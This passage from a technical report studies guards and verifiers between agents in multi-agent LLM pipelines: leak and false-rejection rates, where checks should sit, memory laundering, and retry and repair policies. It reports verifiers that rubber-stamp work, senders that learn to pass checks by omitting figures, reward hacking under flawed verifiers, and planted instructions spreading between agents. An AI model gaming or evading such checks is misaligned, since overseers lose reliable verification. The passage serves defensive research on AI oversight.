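| Kim and colleagues | Software and data tasks | Three small models, pooled | 6.6% | 49.4% | 305 / 778 |
| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | Retail service | Six models, pooled | 17% | 39% | 92 / 137 |
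| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | Airline service | Five models, pooled | 41% | 39% | 17 / 41 |
| *VerifierBench* | Tool calls, state changes and code | GPT-6-astra (writes a program) | at most 32.6% | at most 5.4% | 1,566 / 3,427 |
| Dücker and colleagues | Single banking criteria | Gemini 3 Flash | 6.8% | 13.8% | 1,633 / 831 |
| Dücker and colleagues | Single banking criteria | GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 1,633 / 831 |
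| Dücker and colleagues | Single banking criteria | GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.3% | 2.7% | 1,633 / 831 |

The three banking rows are comparable because only the model changed. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. For example, the leak rates of 13.8% for Gandalf and 49.4% for the Verifiers in *TeamBench* do not show that Gandalf is three or four times better.

One reason is that the guards judge items of different sizes. The banking verifier judges one criterion at a time, while the others judge a whole piece of work. If a guard accepts a report only when it meets ten criteria, and has an independent 6.8% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it will reject 51% of sound reports.

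The faulty items also differ in difficulty. In three of the studies, agents made the mistakes while trying to do the work. *VerifierBench* constructed most of its faulty cases on purpose, and those range from unfinished work, which is easy to catch, to attacks on the check. A verifier's leak rate depends on the mix of faulty items as much as on the verifier.

The standard of correctness also varies. It can be a grading script, the final state of a database, a vetted reference program, or a banker's judgment. The treatment of missing answers differs too. *TeamBench* leaves them out of the main rates, the harness study treats unreviewed episodes as not rejected, and *VerifierBench* counts them as errors. Gandalf retries any criteria that have no verdict. *VerifierBench* gives every task equal weight, while the other rates pool all items, which gives more weight to tasks with more items.

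These differences limit what the table can show, but no row has both a false rejection rate and a leak rate below 5%. Designers would want both rates that low in a guard that checks every hand-over.

### Passing by default

Kim and colleagues examined the 384 wrongful approvals and found that some Verifiers, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, approved work without looking at the Executor's evidence. Others, especially Gemini-3 Flash, repeated the Executor's claim to have finished without checking it against the requirements. Some tried to edit the work instead of judging it. The Verifiers' instructions told them to pass work only when it satisfied every requirement, so a strict instruction was evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

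People under the same conditions behaved similarly. When one person worked with two agents, the median session lasted three minutes, and the person declared the work a pass in 16 of 17 sessions. Only 4 of the 17 submissions passed every check in later grading.

The surrounding software can also favor approval. In the harness study, the program rejected an episode only if the verifier's answer contained the word "INCOMPLETE", so an answer that was cut off, off topic or worded differently would have counted as approval. A guard between agents could instead require explicit approval and reject or hold any message that didn't receive it.

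### Checks stricter than the task

The false rejections in *VerifierBench* often come from a condition that the model writing the check added on its own. In one banking task, an agent had to submit a credit card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6-astra wrote a check with a list of permitted operations to catch unrelated changes to the account. The list left out a harmless query that reads the customer's dispute history. All nine sound cases used that query, so the check rejected them all.

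In a retail task, the check had to count three office items in an order. Its keyword list omitted headphones, so it found only two and again rejected all nine sound cases. Other checks accepted only one way of writing a currency or a device number. A check on the Boeing pipeline that required the word "billion" would similarly reject a correct figure in millions.

The models tested their programs, but the tests often missed these faults. The researchers studied 16 faulty programs in detail. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that its own condition happened to allow, and for the rest, no correct solution had passed in the model's tests. Since the researchers chose these 16 programs to explain known failures, the even split doesn't show how common each problem is. The meaning-preserving edits described earlier could expose such faults.

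### Verdicts without the evidence

Some verifiers lack the evidence they need to check an agent's claims. The verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* saw at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, and had no access to the database. If an agent told a customer that it had issued a refund, the verifier could judge only whether the conversation sounded complete. The *TeamBench* Verifiers had the files but could not run the tests that would determine whether the work passed.

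Dücker and colleagues compared verifiers with different access to the evidence. AutoRubric reads a record of the agent's actions but doesn't open the finished files. On the banking tasks, it misjudged 5.9% of criteria about single data points, which the record usually contains, and 17.0% of criteria about visual presentation. Gandalf, which can open the files, still misjudged 16.1% of the presentation criteria, so access to the files isn't enough for every judgment.

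Missing evidence can cause false rejections as well as leaks. Archipelago, which turns changed files into text before judging them, did almost as well as Gandalf on the banking tasks. On a second set of tasks, such as sending messages and making bookings, success often depended on changes that an agent's tools had made outside those files. Archipelago wrongly rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that the work had met on these tasks, compared with about 6 for Gandalf. The verifiers differ in other ways too, so access to evidence may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with Archipelago rejecting whatever it couldn't confirm.

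Extra access helps a guard only if it provides information the guard doesn't already have. Giving Gandalf direct connections to market data and company filings didn't measurably improve its results on the banking tasks, probably because the agents had already saved the relevant data in files that Gandalf could read. Access to Boeing's filing would help a guard on the Researcher's message much more, since the message contains only the Researcher's version of the figure.

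### Blind spots that guard and sender share

A guard adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the sender. The verifier in the harness study always used the same model as the agent it checked, which makes shared errors likely, although the study had no second model for comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite companion work in which two instances of one model mostly failed on the same missions, which also suggests shared errors.

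Using different models might help, but the separate error rates aren't enough to work out by how much. At the leak rates measured in *TeamBench*, a guard that required approval from both GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 would leak 22% of failing work if their errors were independent, but anywhere from 0% to 36% depending on how much the errors overlapped. To find the actual rate, a team would have to run both verifiers on the same faulty items and count how many both approve.

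The closest evidence is an audit in which Kim and colleagues asked the same three models to judge 285 runs. Without the grading script's verdict, the models agreed little more often than chance would predict (Fleiss's kappa was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini-3 Flash approved 53.3% of the runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 10.9%, and GPT-5.4 Mini approved 9.5%. The script had passed 14.4%.

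The two stricter models' reported rates and agreement imply that both approved about 10 of the 285 runs, compared with about three if their decisions were independent. Some of those joint approvals were presumably correct, so the overlap doesn't measure shared errors. The low overall agreement suggests that these models don't all make the same mistakes, but much of the disagreement reflects Gemini-3 Flash's leniency, and the models are no longer current.

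The audit also found that the three models largely followed the script's verdict when the prompt included it. Agreement among them rose from 0.07 to 0.74, and Gemini-3 Flash's approval rate fell from 53.3% to 14.7%. A guard may likewise defer to the words "checked against the filing" in the Researcher's message, or to an earlier guard's approval. Removing such statements before the guard reads the message would at least make it judge the content for itself.

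## Where in the workflow should guards stand?

In the Boeing pipeline, a guard could check any of the three hand-overs or the finished report. A single check at the end covers every agent's mistakes, but by then the Writer has worked the cost figure into a story about supply chains. A guard after the Researcher receives the figure as a plain number, but it can't catch later mistakes. Singh and Pawar, who designed the pipeline, ran the main experiment on this choice.

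### Errors become harder to find

Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about company filings with known answers. For each question, a program altered two or three figures in the Researcher's text before passing it on, for a total of 346 across all questions. It changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each agent, two detectors checked for the altered figures. GPT-4o judged whether the numbers were plausible without seeing the filings, and a program compared them with reference values and with the Researcher's original text.

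| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection rates dropped most when the Analyst turned the figures into ratios and growth rates. To check a rise of 8.3%, a detector needs both of the figures behind it. The Reviewer made few changes, and detection rates barely moved at that stage.

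Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the altered figures survived undetected in the final text. That is probably too high, because a detector also finds nothing when the Writer has left the figure out. In a later test of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no guards, 92.2% of the altered figures were in the Analyst's text, but only 65.9% were in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. If figures disappeared at a similar rate in the earlier test, omissions account for part of the fall in detection at the Writer's stage. Omissions explain less of the drop at the Analyst's stage, where few figures went missing.

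A better detector model catches more errors but still misses some. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the altered figures in the Researcher's text and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%, again without the filings. All the models compared did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages, presumably because a wrong cost figure can look as plausible as the right one.

### The same check in different places

In the placement test, every agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a program compared figures with reference values. In one condition, the program checked only the finished report. In another, it checked all three hand-overs and added a note with the correct value for the next agent.

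| | No guard | End check | Guard at every hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar say that this design isolates placement as the only variable, but it also changes whether agents can fix the problems a guard finds. The end check ran after the last agent, so no agent could act on its findings, and the reports were in effect unguarded. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no guard is probably due to chance. The guard by Xie, Zhu and colleagues was similarly ineffective without blocking and rollback.

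A fair comparison would need an end check that could return the report to the Writer with the correct figures, which Singh and Pawar did not test. In their earlier experiment, the comparison program still found 67.1% of the altered figures at the last stage, so such a check might have removed many of them. It would probably find somewhat fewer in practice, because the program in that experiment could also read the Researcher's unaltered text.

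The effect on quality is uncertain too. Reports from guarded runs scored 0.51 points lower than those from end-check runs, but only 0.23 lower than those from runs with no guard. The two unguarded conditions differed by 0.28, although the end check couldn't have changed anything. The evaluator also had no access to the filings and scored only internal consistency, so a consistent report built on $71.2 billion could score higher than an accurate report with a gap in it.

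Such gaps occurred in 87 of the 266 cases (32.7%) in which the guards caught an altered figure. In those 87 cases, the next agent dropped the false figure but did not carry the correction forward. The guards rarely intervened by mistake (0.4%), and they added only about 0.9 seconds per run.

These results apply to large errors in numbers that have a reference value. The smallest change to a dollar amount was 15%, so the Boeing error of about 13% falls just below the tested range. Singh and Pawar expect lower detection rates for errors below 5% because the guards tolerate differences of 2%.

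### What do the second and third guards add?

The first guard caught 75.4% of the altered figures and missed 85. The two later guards caught only five of those, bringing the total caught to 76.9%.

Singh and Pawar model the guards by multiplying the share of errors that each one missed:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This assumes that a guard is as likely to catch an error that an earlier guard missed as any other error. If that were true, the second and third guards would have caught about 48 of the 85. In fact, 23.1% of errors escaped all three guards, more than twice the predicted share. The guards ran the same program with the same reference values, so if the program couldn't match the form of a figure at the first hand-over, it probably couldn't at the next. Fewer errors (16.2%) reached the final report, presumably because the agents left out some figures for other reasons.

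The third guard also looks worse in this calculation than it was. Singh and Pawar use its 89.3% escape rate to explain why checking at the end fails. But the widths of their confidence intervals imply that they calculated each guard's rate over all 346 altered figures, including those no longer in the text. Dividing by the figures still present gives a different picture:

| Guard after | Caught, of all 346 | Still present in the text | Caught, of those present |
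|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column is approximate, but it suggests that the second guard was nearly as effective as the first. The third guard still did worse, perhaps because the figures that got past the first two were the hardest to match.

The second guard may also have helped beyond its five new catches. After the first guard added its notes, 70.2% of the altered figures remained in the Analyst's text, but only 24.6% remained in the Writer's, a much steeper drop than in the runs without guards. The Writer may have followed corrections that the Analyst had ignored because the second guard repeated them. Singh and Pawar recommend paying for the first guard before any other and consider it worth more than the other two combined. Starting there is reasonable, but they never ran the pipeline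 with the first guard alone, so its separate effect on the final report is unknown.

### The end-to-end argument

A much older argument favors checking at the end. Saltzer and colleagues argue that only the programs at the two ends of a communication can fully ensure that it worked, because only they know what it was for. In their file-transfer example, comparing the finished copy with the original catches damage from almost any cause, even an unanticipated one. If the two differ, the transfer can start again.

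Checks along the way can't give the same assurance. A network at MIT used a checksum on every hop between its gateways, the computers that linked its local networks, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data within its memory. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts. An agent poses a similar problem because it takes in one message and writes another. A guard on the Researcher's message can't catch a mistake that the Analyst makes afterwards.

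Saltzer and colleagues do accept intermediate checks as a way to save time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a long file will almost never arrive intact on the first attempt, and repeating the whole transfer is slow. The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which goes wrong 5% of the time, and a perfect end check restarts the whole job after any error. Only 36% of runs succeed, so the system needs an average of 2.8 runs, or 56 steps, to get one correct result. If a perfect guard checks each step and repeats only those that fail, the system needs about 21 steps. Both arrangements eventually give a correct result, unless the system misreads a filing the same way every time.

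Their discussion of acknowledgements also bears on the lost corrections in the Boeing pipeline. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message. These confirmations were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the recipient had acted on the message. Similarly, when a guard sends the Analyst a correction, a later check has to determine whether the Analyst used it.

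### What the endpoint needs

The endpoints in these two cases are very different. In the file transfer, the two computers can compare the copy with the original and start again. In Singh and Pawar's test, the Reviewer has no filings and the end check can't send the report back. The end-to-end argument gives no reason to expect an end check to succeed under those conditions.

Saltzer and colleagues warn that their argument depends on identifying the ends correctly. In a phone call, the network should deliver slightly damaged speech rather than delay it, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy along the way matters more. A check at the end of the workflow that has no source documents and can't retry has much the same problem as the person playing the recording.

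If the final guard had the filing and could return the report, most of the objection to checking at the end would disappear. The guard would still have to work out which sentences depend on which figures, and a record of where each claim came from would help. But a final check would be too late if an agent had already made a payment or sent an email, so a guard has to stand before any action that the system can't undo.

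*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes such a guard for agents with access to an email store. One agent approves requests and another, the Executor, carries them out. The Executor requires a signed token that is valid for one task and one use, and it independently checks whether the system's policy allows the action. An attacker who controls the approving agent and has its signing key can forge a token, but would still have to get past the Executor's policy check.

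A system can also check both the hand-over and the result. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), agents pass on requirements as conditions that a program can evaluate. The program first checks that the conditions are valid and belong to the current task, then tests the complete final decision against them. Both checks take microseconds, so there is little reason to skip either. The method is less suitable for messages like the Writer's explanation about supply chains, which are hard to express as conditions.

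### Clean messages before summarising them

Memory needs a guard at the point where text enters it, because a summary can remove the signs that a later guard would look for. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, call this memory laundering. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 pairs of online discussions in which each agent read the previous message and a running summary. Both discussions in a pair had the same conditions, except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. The researchers rated each text with Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1.

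Every summary scored below 0.5, the threshold that the researchers used for toxic text, even when the discussion had been hostile. A summary might say only that the discussion had become heated. The messages that followed nevertheless averaged 0.141 after a hostile start, compared with 0.001 after a constructive one. Wang and colleagues call this difference the sub-threshold propagation gap:

gap = average toxicity after clean-scoring summaries in hostile runs − the same average in constructive runs

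A stricter threshold might have caught some of these summaries, since they averaged 0.085 in hostile runs and 0.0007 in constructive ones. Wang and colleagues report that at least 99% of summaries counted as clean even at a threshold of 0.03. That figure can't be right for the hostile runs if their summaries averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.5.

They also varied what the later agents could read and where they cleaned the text:

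| Condition | Average rise in toxicity | Gap after clean-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read the whole transcript | 0.268 | no summaries |
| Agents read only the previous message | 0.166 | no summaries |
| Agents read only the summary | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Agents read the summary and the previous message | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Toxic summaries rewritten | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Toxic messages redacted before summarising | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
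| Toxic messages rewritten before summarising | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Most of the visible effect came from the original messages. The summary's separate effect is less certain because the two measures differ. When agents read only the summary, all the summaries scored as clean, so both measures should cover much the same messages, yet one shows a rise of 0.012 and the other 0.097.

Both measures favor cleaning the messages before summarising them, but timing may be only part of the reason. Redacting a stored message also changes the copy that the next agent reads directly, so this guard covers both that copy and the summary, while a guard on the summary covers only the summary.

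An ablation with Llama 3.1 8B supports guarding both the transcript and the memory. Cleaning only the transcript reduced the average rise from 0.130 to 0.031, cleaning only the memory reduced it to 0.081, and cleaning both reduced it to 0.011. The hidden gap was small in this model even without a guard (0.015, with a standard error of 0.008), so the evidence for laundering comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini. All these discussions were short simulations, and Wang and colleagues present them as evidence of a mechanism, not of how often it occurs in practice.

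Their experiments concern tone, but a false figure could leave similar traces. A summary of the Boeing report might drop the $71.2 billion and keep "costs are rising sharply", so there would be no figure to check against the filing. Singh and Pawar recommend checking text before every write to memory, because an error stored in memory reaches every agent that later reads the entry.

Summaries can also remove a guard's warnings. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), one small model summarised a note marked as unverified, a second compressed the summary for storage, and a third decided whether to approve the request. With the marker intact, the deciding models approved almost no risky requests but rejected many safe ones, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected every safe one. After the note was summarised and compressed, the models rejected no safe requests, but their approval rate for risky ones rose to between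 0.57 and 0.81. A better summarising model usually kept the warning, but often put it at the end of the sentence, and approval of risky requests stayed high. The software should therefore store a guard's verdict in a separate field that the summarising model can't rewrite, and the next guard should read that field.

### Guards at every agent boundary

Zhaohui Wang, who was not part of the memory study, tested guards at every boundary of another four-agent pipeline in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026). The Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator all used GPT-4o-mini, with separate instructions and contexts. Wang planted text only in the Planner. Depending on the scenario, the text contained false information, a preference, an instruction or a style of speaking.

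When there were no guards, a judge found the planted content in the output of 40 of 100 Planners, 47 Executors, 72 Specialists and 75 Validators. Some agents may have passed the content on without visibly acting on it, which would explain how it showed up more often later in the chain. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, by contrast, errors tended to fade, but those chains dealt with facts that the later agents already knew. An instruction to always recommend Python contradicts no such fact, so a later agent has less reason to reject it. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences still had their full effect ten turns later, while the model consistently rejected a false claim about the capital of France. But two Qwen models adopted false facts, so this difference doesn't hold for every model.

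With a guard at every boundary, none of the 100 final outputs contained the planted content. Some of it still got past the first boundary, although Wang describes the result as complete blocking at the boundaries. At least one agent was contaminated in 60 of the guarded runs, and the average across all 100 was 0.74 contaminated agents per run. That makes 74 contaminated agents, so at least 14 were not the first in their run. The later guards, or the agents themselves, stopped the content before it reached the final output.

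The guard also had an advantage that a working system would usually lack, because it compared each output with a known-good reference produced before Wang planted the text. A team with such a reference for every new task wouldn't need the agents. Wang calls the result an upper bound. Wang also didn't test a guard at only one boundary, so the experiment shows that checking between agents can work but not which boundary matters most.

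Wang's more practical alternative is to have a model check the output in a fresh context that doesn't contain the planted text. In tests of eight models outside the pipeline, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Having a model check itself in the original context was less reliable. It cut contamination by 45% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and made no difference with GPT-4o-mini, while contaminated runs rose from 14 to 16 out of 20 with Claude Sonnet 4. That increase could easily be due to chance, but the results still favor giving the guard its own context. A guard placed after the sender does little good if it reads the same planted text that misled the sender.

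### Which cases to check on a limited budget

Running a strong verifier at every hand-over may be impractical. One option is to check the agents that influence many others, as the Balanced mode of the guard by Xie, Zhu and colleagues does. When several agents answer the same question, a team could also use their votes to choose which answers to check. Choosing the answers with close votes can be a mistake if the agents rely on the same evidence.

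*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of nine agents voting yes or no. In ordinary cases, each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, something such as a faulty source misleads them all, and each is then wrong 80% or 90% of the time. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer.

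The model's formulas give the chance that the majority is wrong for each possible vote:

| Vote | Majority wrong, if 80% err in a shared failure | Majority wrong, if 90% err in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

With the stronger shared failure, a unanimous vote is less reliable than a vote of 5 to 4. In an ordinary case, all nine agents are right with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, and almost never all wrong. In a shared failure, all nine are wrong with probability 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. Weighting these by how often each situation occurs gives the share of unanimous votes that are wrong:

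(0.1 × 0.387) / (0.1 × 0.387 + 0.9 × 0.134) ≈ 24.3%

Shared failures are rare, but they produce unanimity much more often than ordinary cases do.

A fixed number of checks is best used first where a check reduces the expected error most. For each vote, this reduction is the majority's error rate minus the verifier's. The next table compares this ranking with two simpler policies. Each policy checks about a quarter of all cases.

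| Policy | Final error, if 80% err in a shared failure | Final error, if 90% err in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Votes of 5 to 4 and 6 to 3 | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Largest expected reduction first | 7.93% | 6.73% |

When the shared failure is milder, checking close votes works as well as the best ranking. When it is stronger, checking close votes is worse than choosing at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first, then 5-to-4 votes.

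A verifier is much less useful if the same evidence misleads it too. If it is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case gives an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, slightly worse than no checks. Checking only the closest votes, which make up 8.26% of cases, could still help a little by lowering the error to 10.39%.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni chose these error rates as illustrations and did not measure them in real agents. They also assume that every check costs the same and that the agents are equally skilled. A team would have to estimate its own rates by checking a sample of both close and unanimous votes against trusted answers. It should also record which source each agent used, since a shared source can explain why several agents made the same mistake.

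## What should happen to a rejected message?

Suppose a guard rejects the Researcher's message about Boeing's costs. The Analyst still needs a figure, so the software has to respond to the rejection. Resending the same text fixes corruption that happened in transit, but not a misreading of the filing. The guard may also have rejected a sound message, in which case any response leaves the system worse off than if the guard had accepted it.

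| Response | Faults it can cure | Cost if the message was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Resend the same copy | Loss or damage on the way | A short delay, and possibly a duplicate action |
| Regenerate (ask the sender for a new message) | Mistakes that the sender doesn't make every time | Another model call, and the new message may be worse |
| Repair in place | Format errors and wrong values with a known correction | The repair may damage a correct message |
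| Reacquire from the source | Missing, stale or altered evidence | Another lookup |
| Hold for review | Anything the reviewer can recognise | The reviewer's time, while the receiver waits |
| Roll back later work | Errors that other agents have already built on | Agents discard and repeat sound work |
| Stop the run | None, but it prevents further harm | The whole job |

### The arithmetic of retries

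Take again the guard that rejects 2% of sound messages and passes 10% of contaminated ones, in a system where 5% are contaminated. Suppose the sender writes a fresh message after each rejection, with the same 5% chance of error every time. The chance that the guard accepts a given attempt is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.931 + 0.005 = 0.936

The guard therefore accepts a message after about 1.07 attempts on average (1/0.936), and 0.53% of accepted messages are contaminated (0.005/0.936). *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the general form of this result and extends it to chains. In a chain of ten guarded hand-overs, the chance of accepting at least one contaminated message is 5.2%, compared with 40% without guards.

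Retrying replaces rejected messages but doesn't make the accepted ones any cleaner. The same 0.53% of accepted messages would be contaminated if the system dropped every rejected message instead. *Odds Law* (2026) explains why: a guard multiplies the odds that a message is sound by at most (1 − *r*)/*l*, however the sender produced it. Here that factor is 0.98/0.10 = 9.8, so odds of 19 to 1 become about 186 to 1.

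A limit on fresh attempts has little downside, because the chance that the guard rejects three in a row is 0.064³, or about one in 3,800.

### Errors that repeat

Fresh attempts are the best case. If a program has misread the table in Boeing's filing, the Researcher may report $71.2 billion every time. Suppose the guard is a model whose verdicts on the same message vary independently. The chance that it passes the error at least once in five attempts is

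1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With ten attempts, the chance that a contaminated message gets through is 65%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that published reliability figures usually leave out the number of attempts. Two systems with the same guard can therefore have the same published leak rate even though one allows one attempt and the other ten.

The next table assumes that senders always repeat the same message, which is contaminated in 5% of cases and sound in the other 95%.

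| Attempts allowed | Sound messages never accepted | Contaminated messages eventually accepted | Contaminated share of accepted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.53% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 19% | 0.99% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 5 | almost none | 41% | 2.1% |
| No limit | none | 100% | 5% |

The second attempt recovers nearly all the false rejections. Further attempts mostly let errors through, and allowing unlimited attempts makes the guard practically useless. A designer who suspects that senders repeat their mistakes should therefore allow two attempts, or perhaps three.

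If the guard's verdicts on the same message vary, checking it several times and taking the majority verdict is better than accepting it the first time it passes. With three independent checks, the leak rate falls from 10% to 2.8% and the false rejection rate from 2% to about 0.1%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check to make the verdict more reliable from drawing new answers until one passes. It also warns that a model judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be wrong.

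If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same content, resending a rejected message lets no extra errors through, but it can't rescue a sound message either. Regenerating the message may help if the guard rejected it only for its wording, such as "$63,100 million" instead of "$63.1 billion". It won't help with a guard that rejects everything, like the programs behind most of the false rejections in *VerifierBench*. *Veritas* (2026) reports a similar problem on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Most of the tested systems wrote checking programs that accepted only 30% to 45% of the reference solutions, partly because some programs gave no verdict. A sender facing such a guard will use up its attempts or change a correct answer until it passes.

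### How fresh are real attempts?

Most senders probably fall between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between steps of a calculation, so a single average did not describe its behaviour.

Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, compared two kinds of retry on 72 programming tasks. If a set of public tests rejected the first answer, the model either started again from the original task or tried to repair its answer using the test's error report. Hidden tests then determined whether the final answer was correct. The published totals imply the following counts:

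| | Ornith 1.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 37 | 40 |
| First answer wrong and rejected | 18 | 23 |
| First answer wrong but accepted | 17 | 9 |
| Rejected answers fixed by starting again | 6 | 5 |
| Rejected answers fixed by repair | 1 | 6 |

Starting again fixed 6 of Ornith's rejected answers and 5 of Gemma's. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have fixed about 9 and 13. It presumably fixed fewer because the rejected answers came mostly from tasks that were hard for the models.

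The wrong answers that the tests accepted never got a retry. Even if every retry had succeeded, Ornith would have solved only 76.4% of the tasks and Gemma 87.5%. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the public tests checked little more than whether the program would load. A team with a guard that lets many wrong answers through will therefore gain more from improving the guard than from allowing more retries.

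### Telling the sender the reason

When the guard returns a specific reason, such as "the cost figure does not match the income statement", the Researcher can check that figure. Given only "rejected", it may reword a sentence and leave the figure unchanged.

*GRADUS* (2026) describes a case in which a specific reason for a rejection led an agent to correct its mistake. The agent, which handled airline bookings, refused to cancel a reservation because the date of one flight had passed and it assumed the customer had flown. The evaluator told it to look up the flight's status instead of inferring it from the date. The agent did so, found that the airline had cancelled the flight, and correctly cancelled the reservation.

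Telling a model why its answer was rejected doesn't always help, though. In Rykhtik's test, repair with an error report did worse than starting again for Ornith and slightly better for Gemma, but neither difference was statistically significant. The repair prompt also included the rejected answer, which may have led the model to repeat the mistake. The feedback to the airline agent directed it to evidence it had not seen, which is probably more useful than a description of what was wrong with the old answer.

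Feedback may also teach the sender to pass the check without fixing the problem. If a guard keeps rejecting messages over the cost figure, the Researcher can get past it by leaving the figure out, unless the guard also requires one. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the leak rate rises with each attempt for this reason. They propose measuring the rate but don't yet have enough data.

The nearest evidence comes from training, where *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines models that learn from the rewards of a verifier whose flaws stay fixed. In a language model, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. A sender in a retry loop gets only a few rejections and its weights don't change, so the effect is probably much weaker.

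As a precaution, a guard can limit what the sender learns about the check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) hides the verifier's judging process from the answering model so that the model can't tailor its answers to that process. A guard can similarly name the disputed claim and the source to consult without revealing its threshold or the exact pattern it looks for.

### Resend or reacquire?

Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection against the message faults in their study. Execution-side protection resubmits lost requests and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the required evidence and fetches the evidence again if it's missing.

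| Fault | Success without protection | Protection that raised it to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Message never arrived | 0% | Execution-side |
| Message arrived twice | 0% | Execution-side |
| Part of the evidence missing | 55.6% | Evidence |
| Evidence with a corrupted identity | 50.0% | Evidence |
| Old evidence replayed | 100% | None needed |

Of the 106 runs that failed without protection, execution-side protection recovered 67.9% and evidence protection recovered the other 32.1%, with no overlap. This makes sense because resubmitting a request doesn't restore missing evidence, and an evidence check has nothing to examine when no message arrives.

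The split is weak evidence of which protection a working system needs more, because a different mix of faults would have produced a different split. The success rates are consistent with 36 runs of each fault, which would give 72 failures from the two delivery faults and 34 from the two evidence faults.

Evidence protection also corrected errors that did not show in the final results. In a targeted test with the Flat layout, where a second path carries the evidence to the deciding agent, every run succeeded even without protection. But an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs, compared with none of the runs with evidence protection.

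Recovery worked only while the system could still get sound evidence. In the Sequential layout, which has a single path, protection rescued all 18 runs when the researchers corrupted just the first hand-over, but none when they also corrupted the replacement evidence. The Flat layout survived that second test because its other path was intact, but all runs in both layouts failed once the fault reached every path.

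Fetching evidence again only after a failed check saved two web requests per run when nothing was wrong. This cut requests by 15.4% in the Sequential layout and 13.3% in the Flat layout, without changing task success or the number of model calls. But it relies on the check catching contamination. With a leak rate of 10%, one contaminated message in ten would never trigger a new lookup. If a whole report depends on one figure, fetching it twice every time may be worth the extra requests.

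Resending needs more care when the message asks for an action. If an agent orders a payment, gets no reply and sends the order again, the supplier may be paid twice. *RetryBench* (2026) treats a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first attempt had no effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeated order with the same key (an identifier for that one operation) won't cause a second payment. A lookup that finds no payment isn't enough, because the first order may still be in progress.

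### Repairing the message in place

A guard can also correct the message itself, by replacing $71.2 billion with the figure from the filing, for example. This avoids another call to the sender, but the guard will sometimes "correct" a message that was already right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when repair helps. In this report's notation, it is

*b* × (1 − *l*) × fix rate > (1 − *b*) × *r* × breakage rate

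The fix rate is the share of caught errors that the repair corrects, and the breakage rate is the share of wrongly rejected messages that it damages. To avoid doing more harm than good with the guard above, a repair needs a fix rate at least 0.42 times its breakage rate, which most repairs should have. If only 0.5% of messages are contaminated, the fix rate has to be at least 4.4 times the breakage rate. A repair that fixes half of the errors would then do more harm than good if it damaged more than about 11% of the wrongly rejected messages.

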